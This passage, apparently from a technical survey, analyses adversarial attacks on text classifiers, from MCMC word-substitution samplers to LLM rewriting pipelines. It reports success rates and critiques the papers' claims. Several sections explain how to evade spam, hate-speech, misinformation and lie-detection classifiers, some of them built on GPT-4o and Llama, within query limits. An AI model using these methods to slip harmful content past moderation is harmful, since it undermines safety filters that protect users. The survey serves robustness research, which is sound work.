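If the program already visits the two texts in proportion to their weights, these probabilities keep the proportions the same, because the program leaves the original at a rate of $0.40\times0.4\times0.325=0.052$ and returns at a rate of $0.26\times0.2\times1=0.052$.

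Unlike greedy search, a sampler can accept a change that lowers the weight, and it can restore an original word. In the three-word example, greedy search got stuck after swapping A, but a sampler could swap A back and go on to find B and C.

### Fluent sentences with the wrong label

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, used this method for an attack called MHA. Its target is

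$$\pi(x)\propto LM(x)\cdot C(\tilde y\mid x),$$

where $LM(x)$ is the probability of the sentence under a language model and $C(\tilde y\mid x)$ is the target model's probability for a wrong label $\tilde y$.

MHA goes through the words from left to right and starts again at the end. At each word, it randomly chooses whether to replace the word, insert another or delete it. For a replacement, two language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, pick the 30 words that best fit the surrounding text. The program computes the weight of the sentence with each candidate and draws one with probability proportional to that weight. Because this draw already follows the target distribution, the acceptance probability is 1 if the old word is also among the 30. Otherwise, the program could never propose the reverse replacement, so the acceptance probability is 0. Scoring 30 words at each of the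 maximum 200 proposals takes 6,000 queries, which is also the limit in the experiments.

A second version, which can only replace words, uses the target model's gradients to favour words that should raise the wrong label's score. Both versions stop at the first text that changes the label.

The experiments compared MHA with the genetic attack on a recurrent network, using 1,000 IMDB reviews, and on a reading-comprehension network, using 500 SNLI sentence pairs.

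| Dataset and attack | Success | Queries | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, genetic | 98.7% | 1,428 | 421 |
| IMDB, MHA | 98.7% | 1,372 | 386 |
| IMDB, MHA with gradients | 99.9% | 748 | 375 |
| SNLI, genetic | 76.8% | 972 | 834 |
| SNLI, MHA | 86.6% | 682 | 359 |
| SNLI, MHA with gradients | 88.6% | 525 | 332 |

On IMDB, MHA without gradients was about as good as the genetic attack. On SNLI, it succeeded more often, with 30% fewer queries and less than half the perplexity. But the genetic attack could only swap words for near neighbours in an embedding, while MHA could insert, delete, and use any word that fitted the context. Yoo and colleagues could not replicate MHA's results.

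Three volunteers labelled 40 IMDB reviews that all the attacks had altered successfully. Their labels matched the original ones in 98.3% of judgements for the genetic attack, 99.2% for MHA and 96.7% for MHA with gradients. With 120 judgements per attack, the first two differ by a single judgement. The high figures may be largely due to a rule, applied only on IMDB, that prevented MHA from changing emotional words such as "great" or negations such as "not".

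SNLI had no such protection, and an example from the paper shows the result. The first sentence of the pair is "a man is holding a microphone in front of his mouth". The second, "a male has a device near his mouth", follows from it, and the classifier labeled the pair correctly. MHA changed the second sentence to "a man has a device near his car", and the classifier's label changed to "neutral", meaning that the sentence may or may not be true. The new label is correct because the first sentence doesn't mention a car, so this edit is not an adversarial example. The genetic attack produced "a masculine has a device near his mouth", which is bad English but is an adversarial example because it still follows from the first sentence.

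The target distribution favours such edits because it increases with fluency and the probability of a wrong label but does not depend on the original text. Often the easiest way to raise the probability of "neutral" is to write a sentence for which "neutral" is correct. Zhang and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest limiting the distance between the old and new words.

Lower perplexity did not always mean better English. Volunteers ranked 20 sets of SNLI examples from most fluent (1) to least fluent (3). MHA with gradients had the lowest perplexity but the worst average rank, 2.03, compared with 1.93 for the genetic attack and 1.80 for plain MHA. These differences were small.

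### Sampling the number of changed words

Ni, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction*, blame deterministic rules for a poor balance between the number of edits and attack success. They argue that the right number of changes differs from text to text and so can't be set in advance, and that following a ranking of words rules out many useful combinations. Their first point applies to attacks such as BERT-Attack, which only considers a set share of the words, but less to TextFooler and PWWS, which keep editing until the label changes.

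Their attack also samples the number of changed words. At each step, it randomly decides whether to change another word or restore one, then picks the word at random. For a new change, it draws a substitute from the words that are both HowNet synonyms and among RoBERTa's top 30 predictions for the gap. The target distribution multiplies the probability of a wrong prediction by the sentence encoder's similarity score, so unlike MHA's target, it favors text that is similar to the original.

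The decision between changing and restoring depends on saliency, here the drop in the correct label's raw score when the program deletes a word. If $l_1$ is the total saliency of the changed words and $l_2$ that of the others, the program restores a word with probability

$$\frac{e^{l_1}}{e^{l_1}+e^{l_2}}.$$

As printed, this rule could prevent the sampler from moving. In the paper's example, "I do not like this movie because I hate thrillers", the saliencies add up to about 50. Replacing "because" with "as" fools the classifier. But from the altered sentence, the probability that the rule would propose restoring a word is only about $10^{-22}$. The acceptance formula multiplies by this probability, so the sampler would almost never accept the change. Presumably the program scales the saliencies down, or the example uses a different scale.

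A second sampler, called modification reduction, is meant to remove unnecessary changes. It restores each changed word with probability $1/(1+e^{I})$, where $I$ is the word's saliency. It therefore restores a word with zero saliency half the time, and one with a saliency of 2 about 12% of the time. After an acceptance test, the program draws new substitutes for the words that are still changed and tests those too. If words A, B and C have been changed, this procedure can restore A and keep the changes to B and C, which the attack by Zhao and colleagues would not do. It can also miss that solution, so it does not prove that its result has the fewest possible changes.

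The table gives success rates and the share of words changed for attacks on BERT-based classifiers. Emotion is a set of short texts with six labels, such as joy and fear.

| Attack | Emotion | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 90.1%, 10.2% | 90.4%, 15.3% | 96.3%, 5.6% |
| PWWS | 91.8%, 10.2% | 93.9%, 17.2% | 99.0%, 7.8% |
| Swarm | 94.3%, 12.0% | 96.0%, 17.2% | 99.1%, 6.3% |
| MHA | 77.1%, 10.2% | 84.5%, 17.2% | 79.9%, 6.9% |
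| Reversible Jump | 97.1%, 8.5% | 96.4%, 15.3% | 92.1%, 5.9% |
| Reversible Jump with reduction | 97.3%, 7.1% | 98.7%, 11.2% | 100.0%, 4.3% |

### Testing the charge against fixed rules

The complete attack has the best figures in every column, but random sampling alone does not explain these results. MHA also samples at random, and it succeeded less often than both deterministic attacks. On IMDB, Reversible Jump without the reduction stage had a lower success rate than TextFooler and changed slightly more words.

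The reduction stage had the larger effect on the number of edits. Ni and colleagues also added it to TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack, swarm search and MHA, and it reduced the share of changed words for all five. This supports the narrower claim that many attacks leave unnecessary changes in their output. Removing those changes doesn't require random draws, though. A program could try restoring each changed word in turn, but Ni and colleagues didn't compare their method with one that does this.

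Each rival attack kept its own source of substitutes, and the choice of source affected the paper's results on news articles. Against an older neural network, Reversible Jump with reduction succeeded on 93.8% of articles and changed 9.9% of the words. With substitutes from HowNet alone, it succeeded on 85.1% and changed 13.1%. PWWS, which uses WordNet, succeeded on 85.3% and changed 16.5%. The best-matched rival is swarm search, which also uses HowNet. It succeeded on 76.2% and changed 15.5%. Sampling did better than swarm search, but swarm search isn't deterministic, so this result doesn't show how sampling compares with fixed rules.

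The attacks also had unequal budgets. The samplers could run for up to 1,000 iterations, and on the Emotion dataset the full attack took 56 seconds per text, compared with 0.7 seconds for PWWS. The paper reports no query counts, seeds or repeated runs, so it doesn't show how well a beam search could have done with the same number of queries, or how much the sampler's results vary between runs.

*Fraud's Bargain Attack* (Ni, Sun and Liu, 2023), an earlier paper by the same team, makes the same criticism and tests the acceptance formula more cleanly. The attack proposes a substitution 60% of the time, an insertion 20% and a deletion 20%, and it favours words with high saliency. Its target distribution weights each text by the sum of a reward for fooling the classifier and a reward for similarity to the original. The first reward stops growing once the correct label's score falls to $1/K$, where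 $K$ is the number of labels. After that, only greater similarity can raise the weight, so making extra changes just to lower the score further brings no gain.

When Ni and colleagues removed the acceptance step and kept every proposal, the attack's success rate against BERT on SST-2 fell from 99.3% to 52.4%, and the share of changed words rose from 10.1% to 18.1%. Choosing among the proposals clearly helps. But they did not compare the acceptance formula with a program that made the same proposals and kept only improvements, so this test doesn't show whether it is useful to accept some worse texts.

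Their attack also benefited from a larger search space. On news articles with the older network, the full attack succeeded 93.1% of the time, compared with 85.3% for PWWS. When it could only substitute words, as PWWS does, it succeeded 87.0% of the time, so most of its lead came from insertions and deletions.

Some figures in the two papers conflict. For IMDB reviews and a BERT-based classifier with 93% accuracy, PWWS has a success rate of 94.1% in the first paper and 99.0% in the second, while BERT-Attack has 89.1% in the first and 78.1% in the second. Both attacks are deterministic, so these differences may come from using different samples of reviews. On Emotion, running times of 162.4 and 414.0 seconds appear in both papers but under different attacks. Different samples cannot explain this, so at least one of the tables must have the wrong labels.

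*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison. LBA attacks models that return only a label. It first replaces random words until the label changes, then samples better versions of that text. It weighs each version by its similarity and fluency, and by how often changes at the same position have worked before. The researchers gave four rival label-only attacks the same starting method and number of queries, so all five attacks had the same success rate and the comparison was only of text quality.

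In attacks on BERT with 50 queries per short film review, LBA changed 14.0% of the words, while the best competing method changed 21.6%. With 150 queries, the figures were 12.1% and 14.4%. On the longer IMDB reviews, LBA changed 4.2% of the words with 400 queries and 3.7% with 1,000, while the best competing methods changed 14.1% and 8.8%.

Sampling can thus reduce the number of edits when queries are limited. But the attacks compared with LBA also start from random changes, and one of them is a genetic attack, so this isn't a comparison of stochastic and deterministic methods either. LBA also uses a sentence encoder, GPT-2 and a grammar checker to reject weak proposals before it queries the target. This filter could account for part of the advantage, and a deterministic attack could use it too.

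Ten volunteers then labelled 50 altered texts from each attack on each of the two datasets. Their labels matched the original ones for 70.4% of LBA's short reviews and 90.6% of its IMDB reviews, compared with 67.5% and 88.6% for the best rival attack on each dataset. The volunteers still disagreed with the supposedly correct label on nearly 30% of LBA's short reviews.

### Training a distribution by gradient

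The samplers described so far use a fixed formula for the weights. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) instead train a new distribution for each text, until most draws from it should fool the classifier. Their attack, GBDA, needs a model's gradients, so an attacker must have a copy of the target or of a similar model.

GBDA uses a matrix $\Theta$ with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns each row into probabilities, and GBDA draws a token for each position independently. At the start, the original token has a score of 12 or 15 and every other token has a score of 0. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, this gives the original token a probability of about 84% or 99%, respectively.

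Gradients only describe small changes, and a program cannot replace a word by a small amount. GBDA therefore feeds the classifier blends of tokens during training. It adds random noise $g_{i,j}$ to each score and computes

$$\tilde\pi_{i,j}=\frac{e^{(\Theta_{i,j}+g_{i,j})/\tau}}{\sum_v e^{(\Theta_{i,v}+g_{i,v})/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. The classifier receives the average of all token embeddings, weighted by these numbers. As $\tau$ approaches zero, each blend approaches a single token. The blend changes smoothly with $\Theta$, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust the matrix.

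Training minimises the sum of three terms. The first falls as a wrong label overtakes the correct one, the second measures how improbable the text is under a language model, and the third is one minus the BERTScore similarity to the original. Because the fluency and similarity terms are penalties and not hard limits, a text that is disfluent or unlike the original can still get through if it fools the classifier easily enough. After 100 rounds of training, the program draws real texts from the matrix until one changes the label.

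With up to 100 draws per text, GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News, from 97.3% to 4.7% on Yelp and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB. *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) later compared a new attack with GBDA, which it treated as the leading one.

These figures give the chance of at least one success in 100 draws. If a single draw fooled the classifier only 5% of the time, 100 draws would contain a success 99.4% of the time. The low rate per draw matters little to an attacker who can check each draw on a copy of the model, but an attacker with a single try at the real system would need to know that rate.

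Guo and colleagues also trained the matrix on GPT-2 and used the draws to attack BERT. This attack needed only the labels from BERT. They allowed up to 1,000 draws per text. The table shows BERT's remaining accuracy, the average number of queries and the similarity score.

| Attack | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA trained on GPT-2 | 8.8%, 107, 0.69 | 2.6%, 43, 0.83 | 8.5%, 116, 0.92 |
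| BERT-Attack | 10.6%, 213, 0.63 | 5.1%, 273, 0.77 | 11.4%, 454, 0.86 |
| TextFooler | 12.6%, 357, 0.57 | 6.6%, 743, 0.74 | 13.6%, 1,134, 0.86 |
| BAE | 13.0%, 419, 0.75 | 12.0%, 434, 0.90 | 24.0%, 592, 0.95 |

GBDA left BERT with the lowest accuracy and used the fewest queries on all three datasets, though BAE's texts were more similar to the originals. GBDA's query counts leave out its training on GPT-2. TextFooler's counts are identical to those in earlier papers, so the comparison probably reuses published figures. The attacks also had different search spaces, since GBDA can put any token in any position. The researchers report no edit counts, so the results don't show whether sampling reduces the number of edits.

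GBDA's examples have the same weakness as MHA's. One original pair contains a rule about pesticide limits in water and a contradictory claim that "there is no assigned value" for the maximum. GBDA replaced "no" with "varying", and the classifier's label changed from contradiction to entailment, which could well be correct for the new sentence. In a news article about Turkey's talks with the European Union, GBDA replaced "Turkey" with "Barcelona", which changes the facts even though the topic label may still be correct.

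Drawing each token independently also works poorly when two changes are effective only together. If tokens B and C each have a 50% chance of being swapped, only a quarter of the draws swap both. Training can push both chances towards 100%, but then nearly every draw is the same text.

### What convergence promises

Suppose a Metropolis-Hastings sampler can get from any text to any other and does not move in a fixed cycle. Then, as the number of steps grows without limit, the share of steps it spends at each text is guaranteed to approach that text's share of the total weight, wherever the sampler started.

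Running MHA until it converges may serve an attacker worse than stopping early. By Bayes' rule, its target is the language model's distribution over sentences, conditioned on the classifier assigning the wrong label. If the attack started from a negative film review and never stopped, it would eventually produce all kinds of sentences that the classifier labels positive, nearly all unrelated to the review. The altered text resembles the original only because the run starts from the original and ends early.

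Including similarity in the target may not keep edits few, because heavily altered texts vastly outnumber lightly altered ones. For the 20-word sentence with 10 substitutes per word, about 1.2 million texts have one to three changes, and $6.7\times10^{20}$ do not. If each text in the first group had a weight of 1 and each text in the second had a weight of 0.1, the sampler would in the long run spend only about one step in 58 trillion on the lightly altered texts. An attacker who wants few edits needs a target with a much steeper penalty for each change.

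After a few hundred steps, a sampler is usually still far from its limiting distribution. Suppose it changes one word at a time and the best edit replaces "by and large" with "on the whole". The sampler has to pass through phrases such as "on and large". If that phrase has a thousandth of the original's probability and the sampler is as likely to propose this change as its reverse, it accepts the change once in 1,000 proposals on average. Even if it proposed only this change for 200 steps, it would have an 18% chance of accepting it.

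The guarantee also concerns how often the sampler visits each text, but an attack returns only one text. MHA returns the first text that changes the label, and Reversible Jump returns the best one it has visited, so neither returns an unbiased sample from the target distribution. With unlimited time, the sampler would visit every minimal edit, but so would a program that picked texts at random.

In *Fraud's Bargain Attack*, Ni and colleagues expect the sampler to converge to a single good text, although the theory only guarantees convergence to a distribution. They also present a proof that their proposals are "aperiodic", meaning free of fixed cycles, but it instead shows that the proposals can turn any text into any other. The sampler does avoid fixed cycles, for the simpler reason that it can leave the text unchanged.

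Ni and colleagues conclude that Reversible Jump converges after 100 iterations because its average success rate and similarity level off, but this can also happen when every run is stuck near its starting text. They also cite the total variation distance between the proposals and the target, which is 0.89 for the full attack against BERT and higher for the other attacks. This distance usually ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Some of the reported values exceed 1, so the scale probably runs to 2, but even then 0.89 is far from zero. Testing convergence would also require comparing the target with the texts the sampler has reached after a given number of steps, rather than with its proposals.

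Guo and colleagues claim a convergence guarantee for LBA too, but the standard theorem assumes a fixed target, and LBA changes its target during the run. It counts how often each position has been involved in a success and applies a softmax to the counts. A position with ten more successes than another therefore gets about 22,000 times its weight. The counts keep growing, so the differences between them can too, and the method does not ensure that the target ever settles.

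## Letting a language model rewrite the text

Most of the attacks described so far change single words, even when a language model suggests the substitutes, as in BERT-Attack. In a generative attack, a language model rewrites a phrase, a sentence or the whole text. The new version can differ from the original in length, word order and sentence structure.

In an example from *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024), Gemma 2B, a small Google model, rephrased "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". The meaning is the same, but the model replaced three words, "is resulting in", with two, "has caused", which one-for-one substitution cannot do.

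### Why edit count stops working

The edit count compares two texts position by position. For the sentence about food prices, it is seven out of eleven words, partly because the new version is one word shorter, which moves "widespread" up one place and makes it count as changed. Counting the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other gives six. Przybyła and colleagues count each unbroken run of changed words as one change, which gives three.

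Changes in word order cause bigger problems. "On Saturday the shop closed" and "The shop closed on Saturday" mean the same thing but differ in all five word positions. Inserting "not" is a single edit but can reverse a sentence's meaning.

The idea of a minimal edit also does not apply to generative attacks, because it depends on fixed candidate sets. The search space is whatever the model might write, so no program can list all the smaller changes and show that they fail.

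Researchers therefore rely more on similarity scores for whole texts, but these can also mislead. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) scored two sentences with opposite meanings, one calling a project "a complete success" and the other "a complete failure". The pair's similarity was 0.82 with the Universal Sentence Encoder and 0.96 with BERTScore. A spam message and a rewrite that had fooled the target model scored lower, at 0.29 with the encoder and 0.83 with BERTScore. Yet both texts urged the reader to call the same phone number, though the rewrite invented a billing change as the reason.

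### Rewrite and Rollback

The attack in *R&R* keeps each rewrite short. The 2021 version only rewrote, and the researchers added the rollback step in 2022. The later version works as follows:

1. Pick three consecutive words at random and put two, three or four blanks in their place.
2. Draw a word for each blank. The probabilities combine BERT's predictions for the gap with a preference for words that restore the meaning lost from the original.
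3. Score the new text and decide whether to keep it.
4. After every ten rewrites, try to undo the edits in texts that already fool the classifier.

The score of an altered text $u$, compared with the original $x$, is

$$C(u)=5\min\left(1-\frac{\text{ppl}(u)}{\text{ppl}(x)},0\right)+20\min\left(s-0.95,\,0\right)+2\min\left(\log p_{w}-\log p_{y},\,0\right),$$

where ppl is perplexity, $s$ is the sentence encoder's similarity score, $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label and $p_w$ that of the likeliest wrong one. No term can exceed zero. A text reaches the maximum of zero if it is at least as fluent as the original, has a similarity of 0.95 or more, and fools the classifier.

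The program keeps every rewrite that raises the score. If a rewrite lowers the score by $d$, the program keeps it with probability $e^{-d}$. For example, if similarity drops from 0.95 to 0.90 and nothing else changes, the score falls by one point and the program keeps the rewrite 37% of the time. This resembles Metropolis-Hastings sampling but leaves out the proposal probabilities, so the usual convergence guarantee doesn't apply. The researchers found that the omission favours high-scoring texts, which helps the attack.

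They also ran a comparison that Ni and colleagues did not. On news topics and fake news, a version that kept only improvements succeeded less often than the version that sometimes accepted a worse text. Both versions drew their rewrites at random, so the comparison tests only the rule for accepting them.

Rollback makes no random draws. The program finds the smallest set of one-word edits that would restore the original, then goes through the text from right to left and undoes each edit that isn't needed to fool the classifier. In the earlier three-word example, suppose the attack has swapped A, B and C. Restoring C would raise the correct label's score to 0.62, and restoring B would raise it to 0.60, so both swaps stay. With A restored, the score is only 0.45, so rollback undoes that swap and finds the two-word edit. It can miss a smaller edit that requires undoing two changes at once or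 choosing different words.

The researchers attacked three classifiers on five tasks and counted an attack as successful only if the similarity was at least 0.95. The table shows success rates against BERT. CLARE, a competing attack, uses a language model to fill one blank at a time.

| Task | R&R | CLARE | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 54.1% | 28.8% | 16.8% |
| Film reviews | 63.4% | 48.4% | 26.0% |
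| Question types | 10.8% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Hate speech | 55.3% | 31.0% | 30.6% |
| Fake news | 57.0% | 48.9% | 29.9% |

R&R's average lead over CLARE was 16.2 points on BERT, 12.8 on the larger RoBERTa and 14.0 on FastText, a simpler classifier. Its successful texts had an average similarity of about 0.97 or 0.98. TextFooler's rates are far below the 87% that Jin and colleagues reported for film reviews and news topics, largely because the similarity threshold is strict. R&R has an advantage here because its score uses the same encoder and cut-off as the test, but it also led in most comparisons at looser thresholds.

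In a separate test of rollback, the attack did worst with none and better with a single rollback at the end. Repeated rollbacks helped more, because later rewrites could repair grammar that a rollback had broken.

The R&R paper reports running time instead of the number of queries to the classifier. An attack on a short film review took 15.8 seconds on average, compared with 0.45 seconds for TextFooler. R&R works on 50 copies of a text at once and rewrites each up to 200 times, so it could need 10,000 queries, plus those for rollback. It usually needs fewer because it stops once half of the copies fool the classifier.

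In a story about DNA evidence, one successful edit changed "private lab" to "bio testing company", which changed the predicted topic from technology to business. The sentence still reads naturally with three words in place of two. But the new phrase also sounds more commercial, so there is some justification for the new prediction.

### Pipelines of cooperating models

Sultana and colleagues' Dynamic Deceptor (DyDec) uses a language model to rewrite the whole text and further calls to guide and check the rewrite. One model explains why the target model chose its label, and a second turns the explanation into an instruction specific to that text. A third writes the new version, and a fourth rates its similarity to the original from 1 to 10. If the new version fails to fool the target or its rating is too low, the pipeline uses that result to write a new instruction, for up to eight rounds.

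Static Deceptor (StaDec) leaves out the explanation and the tailored instruction. The writing model receives general instructions and, after each attempt, feedback on whether the text fooled the target and passed the similarity check. Both pipelines need only the target's label.

The targets were GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both from 2024. In the main experiment, the target model also filled every role in the attack. The researchers used 300 texts from a general spam dataset and 100 from each of the other four, and attacked only those that the target classified correctly. The table shows success rates.

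| Task | Llama, DyDec | Llama, StaDec | GPT-4o, DyDec | GPT-4o, StaDec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 63.5% | 74.0% | 51.5% | 25.3% |
| General spam | 61.3% | 75.4% | 47.4% | 44.1% |
| Hate speech | 98.9% | 89.7% | 96.8% | 92.0% |
| Toxic comments | 86.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Fake news | 100% | 100% | 65.5% | 63.1% |

The paper reports costs but not call counts. DyDec cost 7 cents per text with GPT-4o, and StaDec cost 1.5 cents. According to the pseudocode, DyDec makes 6 to 43 calls per text, including the call that classifies the original. Two to nine of these are queries to the target. StaDec makes the same number of queries to the target but, judging by its description, no more than 25 calls in total. TextFooler averaged 166 queries on short film reviews, though against a much smaller model. A generative attack can therefore need few queries to the target because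 it relies more on other calls.

The similarity scores depend on which model assigns them. For GPT-4o, the pipeline's own checker gave average ratings between 7.6 and 8.6 out of 10 on the four tasks with reported scores, while the Universal Sentence Encoder's averages were between 0.46 and 0.65, far below the 0.95 that R&R required. On hate speech, Llama's checker gave an average of 7.7, while the encoder gave 0.10. Sultana and colleagues argue that the encoder is a poor measure for rewrites, and their pair of opposite sentences supports this. But their checker is the same model that wrote the text, and they found that it made mistakes. Many of the successful spam messages that StaDec produced with Llama were short fragments of the originals, yet the checker rated them highly.

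A more serious problem is that the rewrites often changed the correct label. In one example from the hate-speech task, the pipeline prompted the writing model to remove any offensive language and make a tweet respectful. The model replaced an insult with "this person", and the target no longer classified the tweet as offensive, which may well be correct. In an example from the fake-news task, the original claim was that a congressman "is responsible for" a federal loan guarantee. The rewrite claimed only that he "supported" it, which could be true even though the original was false.

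Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that their rewrites tended to soften hateful and toxic texts, and that the writer sometimes invented events in the fake-news task. The 97% success rate on hate speech is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o misclassifies hate speech. The same objection applies to their claim that the altered texts also work against other models. All of DyDec's successful hate-speech rewrites passed another classifier, but this would also happen if the texts were no longer hateful.

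Chance also affects these results. When the researchers raised GPT-4o's similarity threshold from 5 to 7, the success rate on spam text messages rose from 48.5% to 51.5%. A stricter threshold should lower the success rate, and they attribute the rise to variation in the model's output. Small differences between the pipelines could easily have the same cause.

### One new token or a new ending

*Adversarial Lens* (Dhole, 2025) compares substitution and generation. Both methods use a token predicted partway through a language model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a small trained add-on can translate the state at any layer into a prediction of the next token. Predictions from earlier layers are often plausible but differ from the final one, and Dhole uses them as replacements.

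The substitution method puts one such token into the text and leaves the rest unchanged. The generation method also inserts the token, but then deletes everything after it and has the model write a new ending. The new ending should repair any grammar that the token breaks, but it may change the point of the text.

The task was to judge the quality of arguments on controversial topics. Llama-3.1-8B supplied the tokens and was also the target. Dhole measured how often the model chose the better of two arguments, using 75 examples. Accuracy fell from 0.42 to 0.34 when the prompt contained a few rated examples, and from 0.60 to 0.57 after fine-tuning. These drops amount to about six and two examples, so they could be due to chance.

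Dhole also varied the layer and the position of the new token, with 36 combinations for each method. Average accuracy was similar, at 0.41 with substitution and 0.39 with generation, but it varied much more with generation (0.25 to 0.59) than with substitution (0.37 to 0.48). Some combinations raised accuracy above its original level. Several of the figures can't come from 75 examples, so some combinations must cover fewer, probably because short arguments have no token at the later positions.

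Generation lowered accuracy most when the new token came early. At position 16, average accuracy was 0.29 with generation and 0.43 with substitution. Generation from that position replaces nearly the whole argument. If the new ending is weaker, a good argument may deserve a lower rating, and the target would be right to give it one. Dhole altered both arguments in each pair but did not check whether the better one was still better.

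The paper describes the altered texts as similar to the originals but gives no similarity scores, so it can't show how much more generation changed the meaning. It also doesn't report the number of calls, but the method needs few because it fixes the layer and position in advance instead of searching for a text that fools the target.

### Readable swaps that change the subject

A language model can also improve the wording without writing whole phrases. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* compares two ways of choosing tokens to swap, both using the same beam search. HotFlip uses gradients to estimate which token would raise the target's score most, ignoring the surrounding words. The alternative takes its candidates from a masked language model, as BERT-Attack does.

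The researchers judged that the masked model's swaps read much better than HotFlip's, based on examples rather than ratings or a readability score. In one example, the attack edited a passage about trees until a search model ranked it first for a question about caffeine and narcotics. HotFlip produced phrases such as "members lifestyle heavily for suspected brasil prison", while the masked model produced "Many roots expand for tons of centimeters".

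The table shows success rates and average numbers of editing steps for attacks on models without adversarial training. Retrievers find passages for a query, and rerankers put them in order.

| Target | Gradient-guided | Masked model |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 100%, 16 steps | 100%, 34 steps |
| Reranker | 97.9%, 62 steps | 93.8%, 88 steps |
| Reward model | 95.3%, 94 steps | 99.3%, 49 steps |

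Better wording took more steps against the two search models but fewer against the reward model. The masked-model attack also doesn't need access to the target's gradients.

An edit can be readable and still change the meaning of the text, and this test allows such edits. By the end, the edited passage about trees mentioned coffee and sleep, which made it somewhat more relevant to the question.

### What temperature zero fixes

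Above temperature zero, the same prompt can produce different rewrites. Suppose two candidate tokens have raw scores that differ by 1. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the lower-scoring one 27% of the time. At 0.1, it does so about once in 22,000 draws, and at zero it never does. Temperature zero therefore removes the random draws from the writing step, so the model produces the same rewrite each time if the prompt, the model and the arithmetic stay the same.

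At temperature zero, each prompt would have one fixed answer, but the attacker would still have to choose the prompt, and a different prompt could produce a different text and a different success rate. Przybyła and colleagues tried six prompts, including requests to paraphrase, to simplify, and to write more or less formally. In early tests, the prompt that most directly asked for changes led to more aggressive edits.

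In a pipeline with feedback, the prompt also depends on earlier results. If the target or the similarity checker returns a different result in one round, the writer receives a different prompt in the next. Setting only the writer's temperature to zero doesn't prevent this.

A new version of the model can also write a different text from the same prompt, and a provider may change a hosted model without the attacker knowing. To repeat a rewriting attack, a researcher needs the exact model version, the full prompts and the temperature.

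A fixed model and prompt still leave several deterministic ways to choose the output. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) shows paraphrases of a film review that criticises "unlikable characters" and "quirky hipness". One beam-search output only added a hyphen to the original. Another, from a beam search set to produce more varied texts, reordered the sentence to begin "the characters are not likable".

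If a rewrite fails at temperature zero, repeating the prompt returns the same text, so the attack needs another source of variety, such as new prompts, feedback or a beam search.

### Natural phrasing and control over the changes

A language model can produce natural phrasings that word replacement is likely to miss. For example, it can change "by and large" to "on the whole" in one step, which a word-by-word sampler can't do. But the model's own tendencies also affect the text, and the attacker can't fully control them.

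*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong these habits can be. In the study, people and Llama 3.3 rewrote personal statements to try to change the answer of a lie-detection classifier built on ModernBERT. Each attacker had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's confidence after each one. Unlike in the hate-speech task, a faithful rewrite can't change the correct label, because the label depends on whether the events happened.

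Llama made lies look true in 90.6% of cases but made true statements look false in only 4.2%. People succeeded about 52% of the time in each direction. The researchers' analysis suggests that Llama made generic changes that the classifier associates with truth, while people used cues to deception more selectively. Llama needed an average of only 2.4 attempts to reach its largest effect on lies. The researchers drew Llama's temperature at random between 0.1 and 1 for each attack, so the results don't show how it would perform at a temperature of zero.

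The instructions allowed a difference of at most 20 words from the original, but in 52 of 330 attacks Llama also wrote at least one version that was too short. The researchers excluded these attacks. A word-replacement program can enforce such a limit exactly, but stating the limit in a prompt does not guarantee that a language model will follow it.

Przybyła and colleagues found that complete rewrites usually contained too many changes to be good adversarial examples, and that small models tended to leave out important parts of long sentences. To regain some control, their method, TREPAT, splits a text into fragments, asks a language model to rephrase each one, and breaks the results into separate changes. In the food-price sentence, these changes are "surge in" for "rise of", "has caused" for "is resulting in", and "unease" for "discontent".

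Beam search then applies the changes to the original, keeping the best five texts at each step, and stops when the target assigns a different label. If "surge in" alone changes the label, the search leaves out the other two changes. The search is deterministic once the model has written its rewrites, and the attacker can see which phrase caused the error.

The researchers tested TREPAT on propaganda, false claims, rumours and highly partisan news. They allowed 50 queries per text in the main comparison, because a real platform might block an account that submitted thousands of versions. They report that it did better than word-replacement attacks under such limits, especially on long news articles. Their score multiplies success by similarity in meaning and by similarity in characters. A rewrite that fools the target and scores 0.9 for meaning but 0.5 for characters gets 0.45, so the score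 penalises new wording even when the meaning is preserved.

Splitting a rewrite into separate changes also rules out some natural phrasings. When a model moves a phrase from the end of a sentence to the beginning, the comparison can record the move as a deletion and an insertion. Applying only one of the two would lose the phrase or repeat it. TREPAT therefore discards changes that only add or only delete words, so it often can't use a new word order.

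## Human judgements of whether the meaning survives

Edit counts and similarity scores are proxies for whether the altered text still means the same thing, which a reader has to judge. When researchers asked people, their judgements were much less favourable than the automatic scores for both deterministic and stochastic attacks.

### Rating a greedy attack and a genetic one

The papers that introduced the best-known attacks reported good human ratings. Jin and colleagues asked people whether each TextFooler text was similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to its original, and scored these answers 1, 0.5 and 0. The average was 0.91 for short film reviews and 0.86 for SNLI sentence pairs. Alzantot and colleagues reported that people classified the output of their genetic attack correctly and found it similar to the original texts.

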